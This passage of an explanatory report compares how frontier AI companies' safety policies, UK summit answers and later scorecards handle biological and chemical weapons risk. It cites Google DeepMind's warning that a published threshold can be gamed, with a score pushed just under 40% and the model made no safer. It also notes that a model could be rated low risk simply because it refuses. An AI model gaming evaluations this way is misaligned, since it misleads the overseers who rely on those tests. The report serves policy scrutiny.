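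The change at the critical level is harder to judge. Meta replaced its plain promise to stop development with the heading "Develop with Mitigations", but says it will continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. As written, the policy still requires Meta to stop developing a model that fails this condition. However, Meta promises to protect the weights of critical models only as far as technically feasible and "commercially practicable", a qualification it doesn't attach to the high level.

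Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* applies the new framework to Muse Spark, a language model that VentureBeat described as proprietary. Meta judged the remaining chemical and biological risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, its own assistant. Meta published scores on several chemical and biological tests in a later report on a variant called Muse Spark Contemplating. The variant scored 90.3 on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, compared with 88.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 90.1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta rated the variant's risk "moderate or lower".

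This is far more information than Meta gave about Llama 2, and shows how much a rating can depend on the form of release. Meta based the rating partly on safeguards, and gave it only for use within Meta AI, a service the company controls. Meta's framework still allows open releases, but requires an updated report when a model moves from closed to open.

### Amazon's framework and Inflection's missing one

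Amazon published a Frontier Model Safety Framework in 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares it with other policies. One of the elements METR identifies is a threshold for dangerous capabilities, whereas in 2023 Amazon had treated even measuring capabilities as an open scientific problem.

Inflection also promised a framework when it accepted the Seoul commitments. In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed it among the companies that had not yet published one. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, and Inflection was still not one of them.

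## How specific were the seven answers when set side by side?

Because the answers differ so much in length and layout, this section compares them on the same five questions. Did the company name biological or chemical weapons as a hazard? Did it describe a test of whether a model would help with such weapons? Did it report a result? Did it set a risk threshold? Did it say what it would have to do once a model crossed that threshold?

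This scale is only a reading aid, and neither the government nor the companies used it. A company can satisfy a later question without satisfying an earlier one. Amazon, for example, reported a general finding about misuse without naming these weapons.

The table covers what each company told the UK, plus the scaling policy that Anthropic's answer summarised. It marks which measures were still plans. Google DeepMind (2023), for instance, was still working out its biosecurity tests, whereas Meta (2023) had finished some weapons tests but said almost nothing about them.

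| Company | Names the hazard | Describes a test | Reports a result | Sets a threshold | Requires an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | In general only: comparison with internet access | In general only: no "added safety risks" | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes: biological weapons | Partly: national security testing by an unnamed third party | Partly: models "appear to be ASL-2" | Yes: substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse | Yes: pause training or delay release until safeguards are ready |
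| Google DeepMind | Yes: biological and chemical weapons | Planned: biosecurity evaluations | No | No: risk categories under study | No: possible safeguards for each category |
| Inflection | Yes: biosecurity, with CBRN to follow | Partly: an investigation, no method given | No | No: internal standards, unpublished | Partly: no launch if a model fails those standards |
| Meta | Yes: nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Partly: "specific tests", no method given | Yes: findings "marginal" | No | No |
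| Microsoft | Yes: biosecurity | Planned: expert red teaming of future models | No | Partly: unpublished thresholds shared with OpenAI | Partly: joint board must approve release |
| OpenAI | Yes: all four CBRN classes | Yes: GPT-4 against search engines | Yes: faster research, in some cases by hours | Partly: the thresholds shared with Microsoft; own policy planned | Partly: joint board must approve release |

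Six of the seven companies mentioned biological or chemical risks. Only OpenAI described a test in enough detail for a reader to picture it, and only Anthropic published a threshold and the action it would trigger.

### Results and thresholds in different answers

No company published both a finding about weapons and a threshold to compare it with. OpenAI and Meta gave findings but no threshold. Anthropic gave a threshold and said its current models "appear to be ASL-2", which is below it, but its answer didn't include the evidence readers would need to check this.

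The companies' incentives probably explain this split. A result describes a model the company has already built, and publishing a reassuring one does it no harm, whereas a threshold restricts what the company may do with a future model, when it may be under pressure from competitors. The results in the answers were all broadly reassuring. OpenAI's was the most useful and the least reassuring, since the company admitted that GPT-4 made research on weapons faster.

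### Would two observers agree?

The government wanted thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold had the most specific wording on misuse of any of the answers. A model would meet it if access to the model would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks.

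Suppose two biosecurity specialists apply this threshold to what OpenAI reported about GPT-4. The first says the model is below it, because saving a few hours on some questions matters little in a project that would take months and need a laboratory. The second thinks the model may be over it, because the savings would add up over many questions and a novice who gets a clear explanation may carry on when he would otherwise have given up.

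Both readings are consistent with the policy. They differ over the word "substantially", and OpenAI's full test records might not resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic did not say how much time a model would have to save, or how many more novices would have to succeed, to meet that description. The threshold for biological weapons therefore does not meet the government's standard.

Anthropic had still specified the tools to compare the model with, the scale of harm that counted as a catastrophe, and the need to ignore refusals that someone who stole the model could remove. The two specialists would therefore agree on what to measure. They would also agree about extreme cases, such as a model that only repeats textbooks, but would disagree about the cases in between, where a company would find it hardest to stop.

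The thresholds that OpenAI and Microsoft shared may have been more exact, but nobody outside the two companies could tell.

### Chemical weapons as part of a list

None of the seven companies described a test, a result or a threshold for chemical weapons alone. Companies that mentioned chemistry did so only as one item in a list or as the "C" in "CBRN". Google DeepMind named chemical weapons among the dangers of future systems, but the tests it was planning covered only biosecurity.

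Combining the categories also hides information. OpenAI had red teamers examine four fields but gave one conclusion for all of them. It could have published the same sentence if GPT-4 had saved the testers ten minutes in biology and five hours in chemistry. Meta went further and put nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons under a single finding.

### Little about users or training data

Most of the references to biological and chemical weapons appear in the companies' answers on scaling and evaluation. This may be because the White House pledges mention such weapons only in the commitment on red teaming. Tests before release show how a model could help an attacker, but companies also need a way to detect when someone tries to use it for an attack.

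According to the questions Amazon reproduced, UK officials pointed out that knowledgeable users can get around a model's controls. They asked how each company monitored for misuse, how quickly it responded, and how it measured whether the monitoring worked. OpenAI wrote that it was reducing its response time but gave no figure. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon gave no figures either, and none of the four described monitoring specifically for biological or chemical misuse.

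Google DeepMind came closest, because its example of a user who gets help to "assemble a bioweapon" is in a section that covers both vulnerabilities and monitoring. But the example concerns flaws that outsiders might report. For monitoring, the company described teams that watched social media, news sites and blogs for emerging threats to its systems. These teams might spot a new jailbreak circulating online, but they would not see a private conversation about a pathogen. The automated systems and human reviewers that Google used to enforce its rules on Bard, its chatbot, would have been more likely to detect one.

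No company appears to have mentioned biological or chemical weapons when discussing training data. Some already had a process that could have covered them. At Google DeepMind, a dedicated team reviewed requests to use new data, with advice from ethics, security and legal staff, and could have the data filtered before use. Amazon checked datasets for bias, toxicity and legal problems, and said it screened out data that could compromise the "reliability or safety" of its models. Either company could have added a biosecurity specialist to these reviews, but neither said it had.

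### Would more detail have helped attackers?

A company might defend a vague answer by arguing that details about dangerous capabilities are themselves dangerous, a point officials accepted in their own document. A list of test questions, for example, shows which problems specialists think an attacker needs to solve. OpenAI used the same argument when it proposed that laboratories share some findings only with one another.

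Another argument against precision is that companies may game a published threshold. Google DeepMind warned that evaluations are open to a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If a company announces that a model must score below 40% on a certain test, its engineers may get the score down to 39% without making the model any safer.

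Both arguments apply mainly to the content of a test. A company can keep every question secret and still publish how many people took part, what training they had, what tools the comparison group used, who marked the results, and what margin would make it delay a release. These details would show readers whether the test could have detected a problem, while telling an attacker almost nothing. Goodhart's law is a reason to change the questions regularly and have outsiders hold them, but a poor reason to have no threshold.

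The answers suggest that companies could safely have said more about weapons. OpenAI published nothing about weapons comparable to its findings on cyber-attacks, another dangerous capability. It reported that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws if the code was short enough for the model to process at once, but was poor at building working attacks on them. It also reported that GPT-4 wrote realistic deceptive messages when given background knowledge about the target.

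OpenAI might fairly withhold a breakdown by field where weapons are concerned, because it could tell an attacker where the model is most useful. That doesn't explain why OpenAI left out the number of testers, or why Meta did not say whether any of its testers knew biology or chemistry.

Around the time of the summit, the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, publicly warned that future language models without suitable safeguards could speed up a bad actor's efforts to misuse biology within 36 months, according to The Stack's *OpenAI, peers warn in Red Team report that AI could support "misuse" of biology*. Since the Forum could publish a dated forecast, secrecy is unlikely to have kept each company from saying what it would do if the forecast came true.

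Inexperience better explains the missing thresholds. The field had no agreed tests, OpenAI had not finished its policy, and Google DeepMind thought the risks were too poorly understood for fixed rules. These were honest reasons in October 2023. But a minister later told the UK Parliament that the published policies were meant "to enable public scrutiny", and most of them contained very little about biological and chemical weapons that the public could assess.

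### Twelve companies' policies in December 2025

Two years later, thresholds for these weapons had become common. In December 2025, METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies, including every company that had answered the UK except Inflection. Eleven listed biological weapons or a wider category that contains them. The exception was Cohere, a Canadian developer, whose policy covered malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory or insecure outputs.

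METR quotes wording on biological or CBRN weapons from all nine policies that contained capability thresholds. Six of the seven companies that answered the UK had one of these policies, though only Anthropic had published such a threshold by the time of the summit. All six had conditions for halting a release, and all but Amazon had conditions for halting development. The comparison covers policies, not test reports, so it doesn't show whether the companies had also become more open about their test results.

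Amazon had changed the most. It had not named these weapons in 2023, but its later threshold is met when a model can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-specialist to "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon. The threshold specifies who gets help and with what, but "reliably" sets a high bar. A model that helped one novice in five to succeed would be very dangerous and might still not meet it.

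OpenAI's 2025 policy set a firmer baseline than before by measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise as people get used to better AI. Microsoft defined four levels of risk by the attacker's education, from a doctorate downwards. Its "low" level includes models that do not respond to questions about CBRN attacks, so a model could in principle be rated low because it refuses. But METR lists Microsoft among the seven companies that planned to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, which should reduce that problem.

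Two specialists could still disagree about whether a model had crossed one of these thresholds. Anthropic's threshold, in the edition METR compared, depends on the word "significantly", OpenAI's and Microsoft's on "meaningful", and Amazon's on "material". The passages METR quotes give no figure for any of these words.

xAI did use a number. It built a set of biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and its criterion for release was that the model answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones. Two observers with the questions and the model's replies could count the answers and would nearly always agree, so this passes the government's standard. But it measures how often a model answers, not how much the answers would help. A model with a great deal of dangerous knowledge would pass if it usually refused, and the questions are internal to xAI, so the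 public can't repeat the count. Here a company met the test of precision with a number that says little about uplift, which is the sort of gap between a threshold's purpose and its measurement that officials had expected in 2023.

Chemical weapons remained secondary to biological ones. Two of the nine companies with thresholds, the coding company Magic and the Emirati company G42, covered only biological weapons, and none of the wording METR quotes sets a threshold for chemical weapons alone.

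New rules may push companies to be more specific. METR prints extracts from two of them beside the company policies. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to "measurable" risk tiers and requires them to cover CBRN risks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a CBRN weapon that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. A chemical attack fits that definition much more easily than it fits Anthropic's example of thousands of deaths.

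METR does not appear to have published a later edition, and parts of this one are out of date. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta revised or replaced their policies in the first half of 2026 or soon after. METR's count of eight companies with conditions for halting development includes Anthropic, which has since withdrawn its original promise to pause.

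## How did reviewers score the answers, and how much did biological and chemical risk count?

A group of 15 people scored six of the seven answers against the government's 42 practices. Anthropic came first with 82% and Meta last with 48%. The totals are a reasonable guide to how much of the government's list each company had covered in writing, but a poor one to biological and chemical risk, because the one practice on testing for biological and chemical weapons was worth 2 of the 84 points.

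Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues reported the results in a rapid review on the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge. The review is undated, but they must have written it before 18 December 2023, because they described OpenAI's risk policy as unpublished.

Reviewers gave a policy 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each it did not meet. At least two people checked every score. The group then converted the totals to percentages and assigned grades from A (90% or more) to F (less than 50%).

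| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Data input controls and audits |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Model reporting and information sharing |
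| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security controls; preventing and monitoring misuse |

The article gives only percentages. The points in the table are the only whole numbers that match them, and the grades follow from the group's scale.

The reviewers reported that no company met more than 82% of the practices. This slightly overstates the result, because a "maybe" earned half marks. Anthropic's 69 points mean it fully met between 27 and 34 of the 42 practices, or 64% to 81%. A vague policy that got a "maybe" on every practice would have scored 50%, more than Meta's 48%.

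The group did not score Inflection, whose policy probably appeared too late for them.

### Where the companies lost points

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI scored within one point of each other, and all three lost the most points on responsible capability scaling. Google DeepMind was still preparing its policy, OpenAI had not published its own, and Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's. The reviewers also had smaller complaints about security. They found OpenAI's security slightly weaker than other companies'. They called Microsoft's excellent but suggested that the company do more to protect its model weights, for example by requiring several people to authorise access.

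Anthropic lost most of its points on training data. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought it had misread the government's question as being only about user data, and so had not described how it collected, audited or cleaned its training datasets. That would be an odd mistake if Anthropic received the question that Amazon reproduced, which was about training data. It may instead have preferred to say little on the subject. Anthropic had the most developed policy on biological weapons, but did worst in one of the few areas where officials had mentioned them.

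The reviewers did not fully explain Amazon's score. They praised the physical security of its data centres, and said it lost points on reporting because it did not mention model cards (short public documents about a model), offer governments more information or commit to outside audits. But reporting is worth only 6 points in total and Amazon lost 35, so most of its losses must have come from areas the reviewers did not discuss.

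Meta lost points mainly on security and misuse. The reviewers connected this with its policy of releasing model weights, and quoted the government's warning about open release. This part of the scoring is the most relevant to weapons, although the reviewers did not mention them.

No company met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, which includes being able to withdraw a model quickly or return to an earlier version. Some may have got one point for it. Google DeepMind's list of possible future safeguards, for instance, included keeping records of where a model was in use so that the company could withdraw it. This is one of the most worrying findings for biological risk, because a company that learned someone was using its model to plan an attack would have very little time to respond. The practice was worth 2 points, the same as exploring a database of AI-generated content.

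No company let outsiders examine its training data, and none did particularly well at sharing information with governments. All six met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety. The reviewers suspected that officials had written this practice too broadly. They were right about weapons, because the government's list of research topics did not include biological or chemical misuse, so a company could earn both points without studying it.

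### How much of the total concerned these weapons?

Each practice was worth 2 points, so anyone can work out the most that a subject could contribute to a company's score.

| Practices | Number | Points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation practice that names biological, chemical and radiological weapons | 1 | 2 | 2.4% |
| All practices that name biology | 3 | 6 | 7.1% |
| The same three, plus the practice on filters, which names weapons in general | 4 | 8 | 9.5% |
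| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | 14 | 16.7% |
| For comparison: identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | 6 | 7.1% |
| For comparison: security controls | 8 | 16 | 19.0% |

Even these small shares overstate how much chem-bio misuse counted, because each practice also covers other matters. The evaluation practice also covers testing for cyber and deception skills, loss of control, societal harms and security weaknesses. A scorer could reasonably have given full marks to a company that tested for most of these but never asked its model about pathogens. The other two practices that mention biology do so only in an example.

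A company that scored zero on the three practices that name biology and on the one about filters, but got full marks for everything else, would have 76 points, or 90%, and an A. If it also scored zero on capability scaling, and so had no thresholds and no plan to pause, it would have 62 points, the same total as OpenAI.

The actual scores show the same problem. Microsoft's answer had one sentence on biosecurity, about future tests, but Microsoft scored a point higher than OpenAI, which had compared GPT-4 with search engines on questions about all four classes of CBRN weapon. Amazon never mentioned biological or chemical weapons but scored ten percentage points higher than Meta, which reported a finding about them.

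Defenders of the scores could reply that general safeguards also protect against these weapons. On this view, a company that can ban a suspicious user or stop a thief from copying its model doesn't need a separate rule for biology. The argument has some merit. The four areas where chemical and biological misuse fits most naturally (scaling, evaluation, misuse and training data) contain 21 of the 42 practices, and therefore half the points. Anthropic, which scored highest, also had the clearest policy on biological weapons.

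General safeguards help only if the company applies them to the danger in question. The scorers checked whether a policy described a filter, so a company could earn points for one that blocked hate speech but let through questions about nerve agents. Assessing how the policies dealt with biological and chemical weapons would require scoring the same 21 practices again, with points only where a company had said how it applied the practice to biological or chemical misuse. Amazon would probably have scored close to zero on that scale.

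### Strengths and weaknesses of the method

The review has merits for something done so quickly. The group invited criticism and put its scores for each practice in an open spreadsheet, where readers could substitute their own and see how the totals changed. Its main finding, that five of the six companies had not published a policy on capability scaling, was correct and important, and does not depend on how the scores were calculated.

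The scoring's biggest weakness is how it used the government's list. The UK Government had offered the 42 practices only as options, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues described them as ones that frontier companies "should be following". A company may have had a good reason to leave out a practice, and the scoring gave no credit for that.

The companies had also written their answers to a different set of questions, and Anthropic had sent its letter before the list came out. The scores therefore partly measure how well each company anticipated the list, or how much of a draft it had read.

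Weighting every practice equally is a further problem, because it makes an area's importance depend on how finely officials divided it. Security has eight practices, two of which are about protective security in general and the screening of staff. Evaluation has four, and the first combines at least four kinds of test. If officials had listed those tests separately, evaluation would have carried more weight with no change in substance. Officials did not rank the practices by importance, so the reviewers had no official weights to use. But equal weights are also a judgement about importance, and few people would defend treating a plan for a biological emergency as equal to a watermark.

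The reviewers scored what companies wrote in their answers, not whether they did what they described. This favours companies that write long answers, and the reviewers noted that Amazon's was short. The scores also leave out what companies had published elsewhere, such as the system cards in which OpenAI described its tests of GPT-4.

The group included researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, forecasters, specialists in AI regulation and people who work on language model security. None listed a background in biology, chemistry or biosecurity. Nine of the 15 signed the article and the other six were anonymous. The group did not report how often two scorers disagreed, which matters because one point separates second place from fourth.

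### Scores for public conduct at the end of 2024

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence of what companies had done. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by then. They used only information the companies had published by 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they examined each company's flagship.

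Two of the four researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, producing 480 pairs of scores. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and all four researchers discussed the rest until they reached a decision. Disagreeing on about a quarter of the pairs is a lot for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers blamed this partly on the vague wording of the commitments. The rapid review may well have had as much disagreement, since it allowed a "maybe" answer and covered equally broad practices.

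The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, to 83% for OpenAI. The seven companies that answered the UK's request averaged 69%. The table shows their results beside those of the earlier review, with the two indicators most directly related to biological and chemical weapons.

| Company | 2023 review of policies | 2025 study of public conduct | Red teaming covers every risk listed in the commitment | Reports safety evaluations |
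|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 58% | 67% | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | 82% | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Google (Google DeepMind in 2023) | 75% | 77% | No | Yes |
| Inflection | Not scored | 37% | No | No |
| Meta | 48% | 67% | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73% | No | No |
| OpenAI | 74% | 83% | Yes | Yes |

The same four companies lead in both, with Amazon and Meta behind them. But the percentages measure different things, so Meta's higher figure does not mean it improved by 19 points.

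To pass the red-teaming indicator, a company had to cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber-attacks, tool use, self-replication and harms to society. Google failed even though its technical report on Gemini covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because the researchers found nothing there on tool use. Meta had tested whether its models would help produce weapons, but it failed because the researchers found no tests for tool use or self-replication. A "no" on this indicator is therefore weak evidence that a company did no biological or chemical testing.

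The "yes" answers are not entirely consistent either. Wang and colleagues failed Google for a gap on tool use, but the reason they recorded for passing Anthropic doesn't mention tool use. It mentions national security, CBRN, and trust and safety.

The indicator on safety evaluations is more informative, because whether a company passed often depended on CBRN. Amazon passed because it reported evaluating its Nova models for CBRN threats, a clear improvement on 2023, when it reported no such evaluation. Meta passed because the model card for Llama 3.3 covered CBRN, along with cybersecurity and child safety. Microsoft published safety results for its Phi-4 model, but failed because they did not include CBRN. IBM and Nvidia failed for the same reason.

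Microsoft's failure concerned Phi-4, its own model. Many of its customers were using OpenAI's models, for which OpenAI did report such tests. But in its answer to the UK, Microsoft had promised outside tests of its own highly capable models, including for biosecurity. By the end of 2024, the researchers could not tell from Microsoft's public documents whether outside experts had red-teamed any of its models.

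Inflection failed all three red-teaming indicators. The researchers noted that it had said its CBRN testing was expanding, as it had also told the UK, but they found no published safety evaluations. Four of its 11 points were for watermarking, and the researchers awarded those automatically because Inflection's main models did not produce sound or images.

Wang and colleagues were also stricter than the 2023 reviewers about security. They wanted evidence that companies protected model weights in particular, and did not count general good practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Google and Amazon met one, and Meta and Inflection met none. The researchers give the average for all 16 companies as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference almost certainly comes from how they score Palantir, a data analysis company, which gets zero in the first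 figure and full marks by default in the second because it does not develop frontier models.

Like the rapid review, the study gives no credit for good work to a company that publishes nothing, a limitation the researchers acknowledged. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and there are sound reasons to keep some security details secret. The study also uses equal weights. The two indicators in the table together make up 6.7% of the total, almost the same as the three practices that named biology in the rapid review, while watermarking makes up 13.3%.

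### Later scorecards

Newer assessments have dealt with some of these problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 explicitly weighted criteria, so that important measures could count for more. It adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so they don't depend on how a government arranged its list.

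The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had contributed to the UK's document, now publishes a regular index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the latest edition. They relied largely on public material and a survey that five of the companies completed. The six categories in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) include risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. None is specific to biological or chemical weapons, so readers still can't judge from an overall grade how well a company guards against them.

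## What did close readers find wrong with the answers?

Several people read the companies' answers closely and argued about them rather than scoring them. They disagreed widely about how dangerous AI was, but they repeatedly made the same two complaints: the companies had not said clearly what would make them stop, and the companies would be judging their own models. Biological and chemical weapons were only a small part of these arguments.

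### The rankings by Soares and Gray

So8res is Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. He was unlikely to be satisfied, because he thought any work towards such AI carried an unacceptable risk and wanted to pause it indefinitely. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, called him "the world's toughest crowd". In his review, posted the day before the summit and based on what he called a skim, Soares found none of the policies even minimally adequate and said he would give every company an F.

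Soares still thought some of the policies were much better than others, as did Matthew Gray, who had read them more closely. In the table, "behind" compares each company with the one above it.

| Company | Soares | Gray |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | Joint 1st |
| OpenAI | 2nd, close behind | Joint 1st |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd, far behind | 3rd, far behind |
| Microsoft | 4th, close behind | 4th, far behind |
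| Amazon | 5th, far behind | 5th, close behind |
| Meta | 6th, far behind | 6th, far behind |

Soares and Gray both put OpenAI well ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had given the three almost equal scores. Mowshowitz also thought the scores underrated OpenAI, and guessed that the scorers had looked at individual points while he and others had judged each answer as a whole. On weapons risks, Soares and Gray's order fits the answers better, since OpenAI had reported a test and the other two had not, though neither reviewer gave this as a reason.

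Soares preferred Anthropic to OpenAI mainly because it seemed to take the possibility of an ASL-4 model more seriously, though he acknowledged that he might have missed something in OpenAI's answer. Gray thought the two couldn't be compared until OpenAI published its risk policy. He also assessed security and safe release separately, and found that different companies were good at each. Amazon and Google DeepMind could cite long experience of protecting their systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to have thought hardest about what their customers might do. A company needs both kinds of protection because someone who wants a weapon could either steal a dangerous model or subscribe to it.

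Neither reviewer ranked Inflection, which had joined the list late. In a later comment, Gray wrote that the company said the right things about red teaming and security but did not address the risks of its own product, an AI companion meant to advise people for years. He worried about AI becoming skilled at influencing people, and did not mention Inflection's biosecurity project. Mowshowitz wrote more bluntly, "There's no content here." That is a little unfair, since Inflection had at least started a biosecurity investigation, but it had reported no findings for him to assess.

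Gray doubted that anyone could learn much by comparing such documents. He noted that one company offered up to $15,000 for reports of flaws and another up to $20,000, and that it was hard to say whether the difference mattered. He thought a meaningful assessment would have to include the companies' records and other statements.

### When would a developer stop?

Soares thought most of the government's nine requests were reasonable, and he was glad that companies were beginning to write down when they would pause. But he objected that developers would keep building stronger models by default, and that even the most conscientious gave only "vague conditions" for stopping. He called this "a clear recipe for disaster". He would have preferred developers to promise not to go further unless they really needed to, and to list what would count as a need.

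The default matters most when a test is inconclusive, which is common with biological weapons. If specialists disagree about whether a model would help a novice, a developer that stops only when it finds clear danger will carry on, while one that needs a good reason to continue will have to wait. In early 2025, Anthropic's expert red teamers were divided in this way over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the company decided that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

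Some readers took Soares's passage as a call to put the burden of proof on developers. Mowshowitz thought it was more about changing the "baseline scenario", in which companies scale because they can. At the summit, Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, chaired a session where scientists and officials discussed the same burden. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of summaries that officials discussed with the chairs, the burden of proof on safety "should remain with the vendors of AI", while scientists would design the tests. "Remain" implies that vendors already carried this burden. The answers to the UK give little support for that, since most of the companies had released models without saying what result would have prevented a release.

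A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that a developer may have to build a model to get evidence that it is safe. Tests on smaller models help, but they can't rule out a new ability in a larger one. A partial solution is to require the developer to show that the model is safe before releasing it or continuing to train it. Anthropic did something like this in October 2024, when it began to treat a model as over the threshold unless the company could show that it was sufficiently far below. That rule is much closer to what the critics wanted than anything in the 2023 answers.

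Anthropic was the only company that had published conditions for a pause, so the critics argued most about its policy. Mowshowitz quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that the policy had no real conditions for stopping, because Anthropic could always install the required security and continue. Mowshowitz largely agreed about training, but thought the conditions for release were firm. The commenter on Soares's post replied that a conditional pause is supposed to let a company continue once it has the required security, and that this rewards a company for preparing early.

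The reply is fair if the security is good enough for the danger. For biological weapons it may not have been, because Anthropic accepted that a state could steal an ASL-3 model at significant expense, and states are the thieves best equipped to use one. Mowshowitz thought a state might well find the expense worthwhile, though he preferred a company that admitted the risk to one that hid it.

Mowshowitz also worried about the safety margin in Anthropic's tests, which relied on a model's abilities growing fairly smoothly as its computing power increased. He quotes remarks made at the summit by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that give some reason to doubt this. Amodei said that general progress was predictable but that it was very difficult to say when AI would acquire particular skills, such as the ability to construct biological weapons. If such a skill can appear suddenly, a model might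 pass one test and be well past the danger point by the next. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it could not yet predict the margin with confidence, which suggests that Mowshowitz was right to raise the concern.

Soares also asked what would happen after a developer stopped. If one laboratory says it can't continue safely but smaller groups are not far behind, its pause gains only a little time. He wanted governments to plan for this in advance. The UK's list of practices covered what a single developer should do after a worrying result, but not how its competitors should respond. Competitors would have received a warning through OpenAI's planned channel between laboratories, but they would not have had to act on it.

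### How much extra risk is too much?

Four months after the summit, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examined the wording of Anthropic's thresholds in more detail. In *Responsible Scaling*, they compared Anthropic's policy with the UK's guidance on capability scaling, in which they counted 27 specific suggestions. Four researchers each chose the six they thought any scaling policy would need to reduce catastrophic risk substantially. They kept the suggestions that at least two of them had chosen and combined two closely related ones, which left seven, and they gave no scores.

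| Practice in the UK guidance | What the researchers thought of Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| Assess risks rigorously | Good combination of tests and forecasts, but tests may miss abilities |
| Monitor models during development and after release | Fairly strong during training, limited after release |
| Set clear risk thresholds | Too vague, and probably too high |
| Continue only with safeguards in place | A strength, though safeguards against misuse were hard to judge |
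| Tell governments when a model crosses a threshold | Almost nothing promised |
| Prepare to pause | A strength other companies should copy |
| Let outsiders verify | Began too late, at ASL-4 |

The judgement on monitoring is a little harsh. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted people as well as automatic systems to look for misuse, and Anthropic had told the UK that its staff reviewed difficult cases. But the researchers were assessing only the scaling policy, which didn't mention those reviews.

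Anderson-Samways and colleagues' main criticism was that experts could easily disagree about when a model had reached the ASL-3 threshold for misuse. They recommended that companies borrow a method from industries where an accident can kill many people. Regulators in those industries sometimes limit how often they will tolerate an accident of a given size. For accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, the researchers found limits ranging from one accident in 10,000 years to one in ten billion years. They tentatively suggested that ASL-4 should begin somewhere in this range, and ASL-3 at a risk 100 times lower.

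If a company chose the most permissive of these limits, a model would reach ASL-3 when it added a one in a million chance per year of a catastrophe, and ASL-4 when it added a one in 10,000 chance. These figures apply before the company adds safeguards, because the level determines which safeguards it needs.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues used the example of biological weapons to compare Anthropic's approach with risk limits in other industries. Anthropic had guessed that ASL-4 might begin when AI became the main source of risk in a major area such as biological weapons. The researchers took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from everything else. They cited an estimate that, without AI, the yearly chance of a biological weapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people was above 1%. On that estimate, AI could add a yearly risk of 1% before a model reached ASL-4,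 100 times the most permissive limit they had found in other industries.

A threshold of this kind also moves with the risk of biological attack without AI. If that risk rose to 10% a year, the risk from AI would have to rise to 10% as well before the strictest rules applied. If better public health measures reduced it, a model could reach ASL-4 without becoming more dangerous. A company could also choose whichever estimate of the non-AI risk suited it. Mowshowitz made a similar objection. He cared about what a model enables and found its rank among other dangers an odd thing to measure.

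The criticism is convincing, but the proposed numerical risk thresholds would also be hard to apply. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails by counting past failures, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks to count. Two specialists who saw OpenAI's results for GPT-4 might disagree by a factor of 100 about the yearly risk, just as they might disagree about the word "substantially". Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledged that very low probabilities are hard to measure, and suggested using qualitative thresholds as well. If a company had to give a figure, it would at least have to say how much risk it was willing to impose on other people. However, the figure would be testable only if it were linked to test scores, and nobody had established such a link.

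Anderson-Samways and colleagues also wanted companies to set separate thresholds for biological and cyber misuse, because a "significant" increase could look very different in each and would need different safeguards. They noted that Anthropic had already started doing this. Its report on Claude 3, published that month, described separate tests for biology, cyber-attacks and autonomy, each with its own ASL-3 boundary. But the company had not linked these boundaries to an amount of expected harm.

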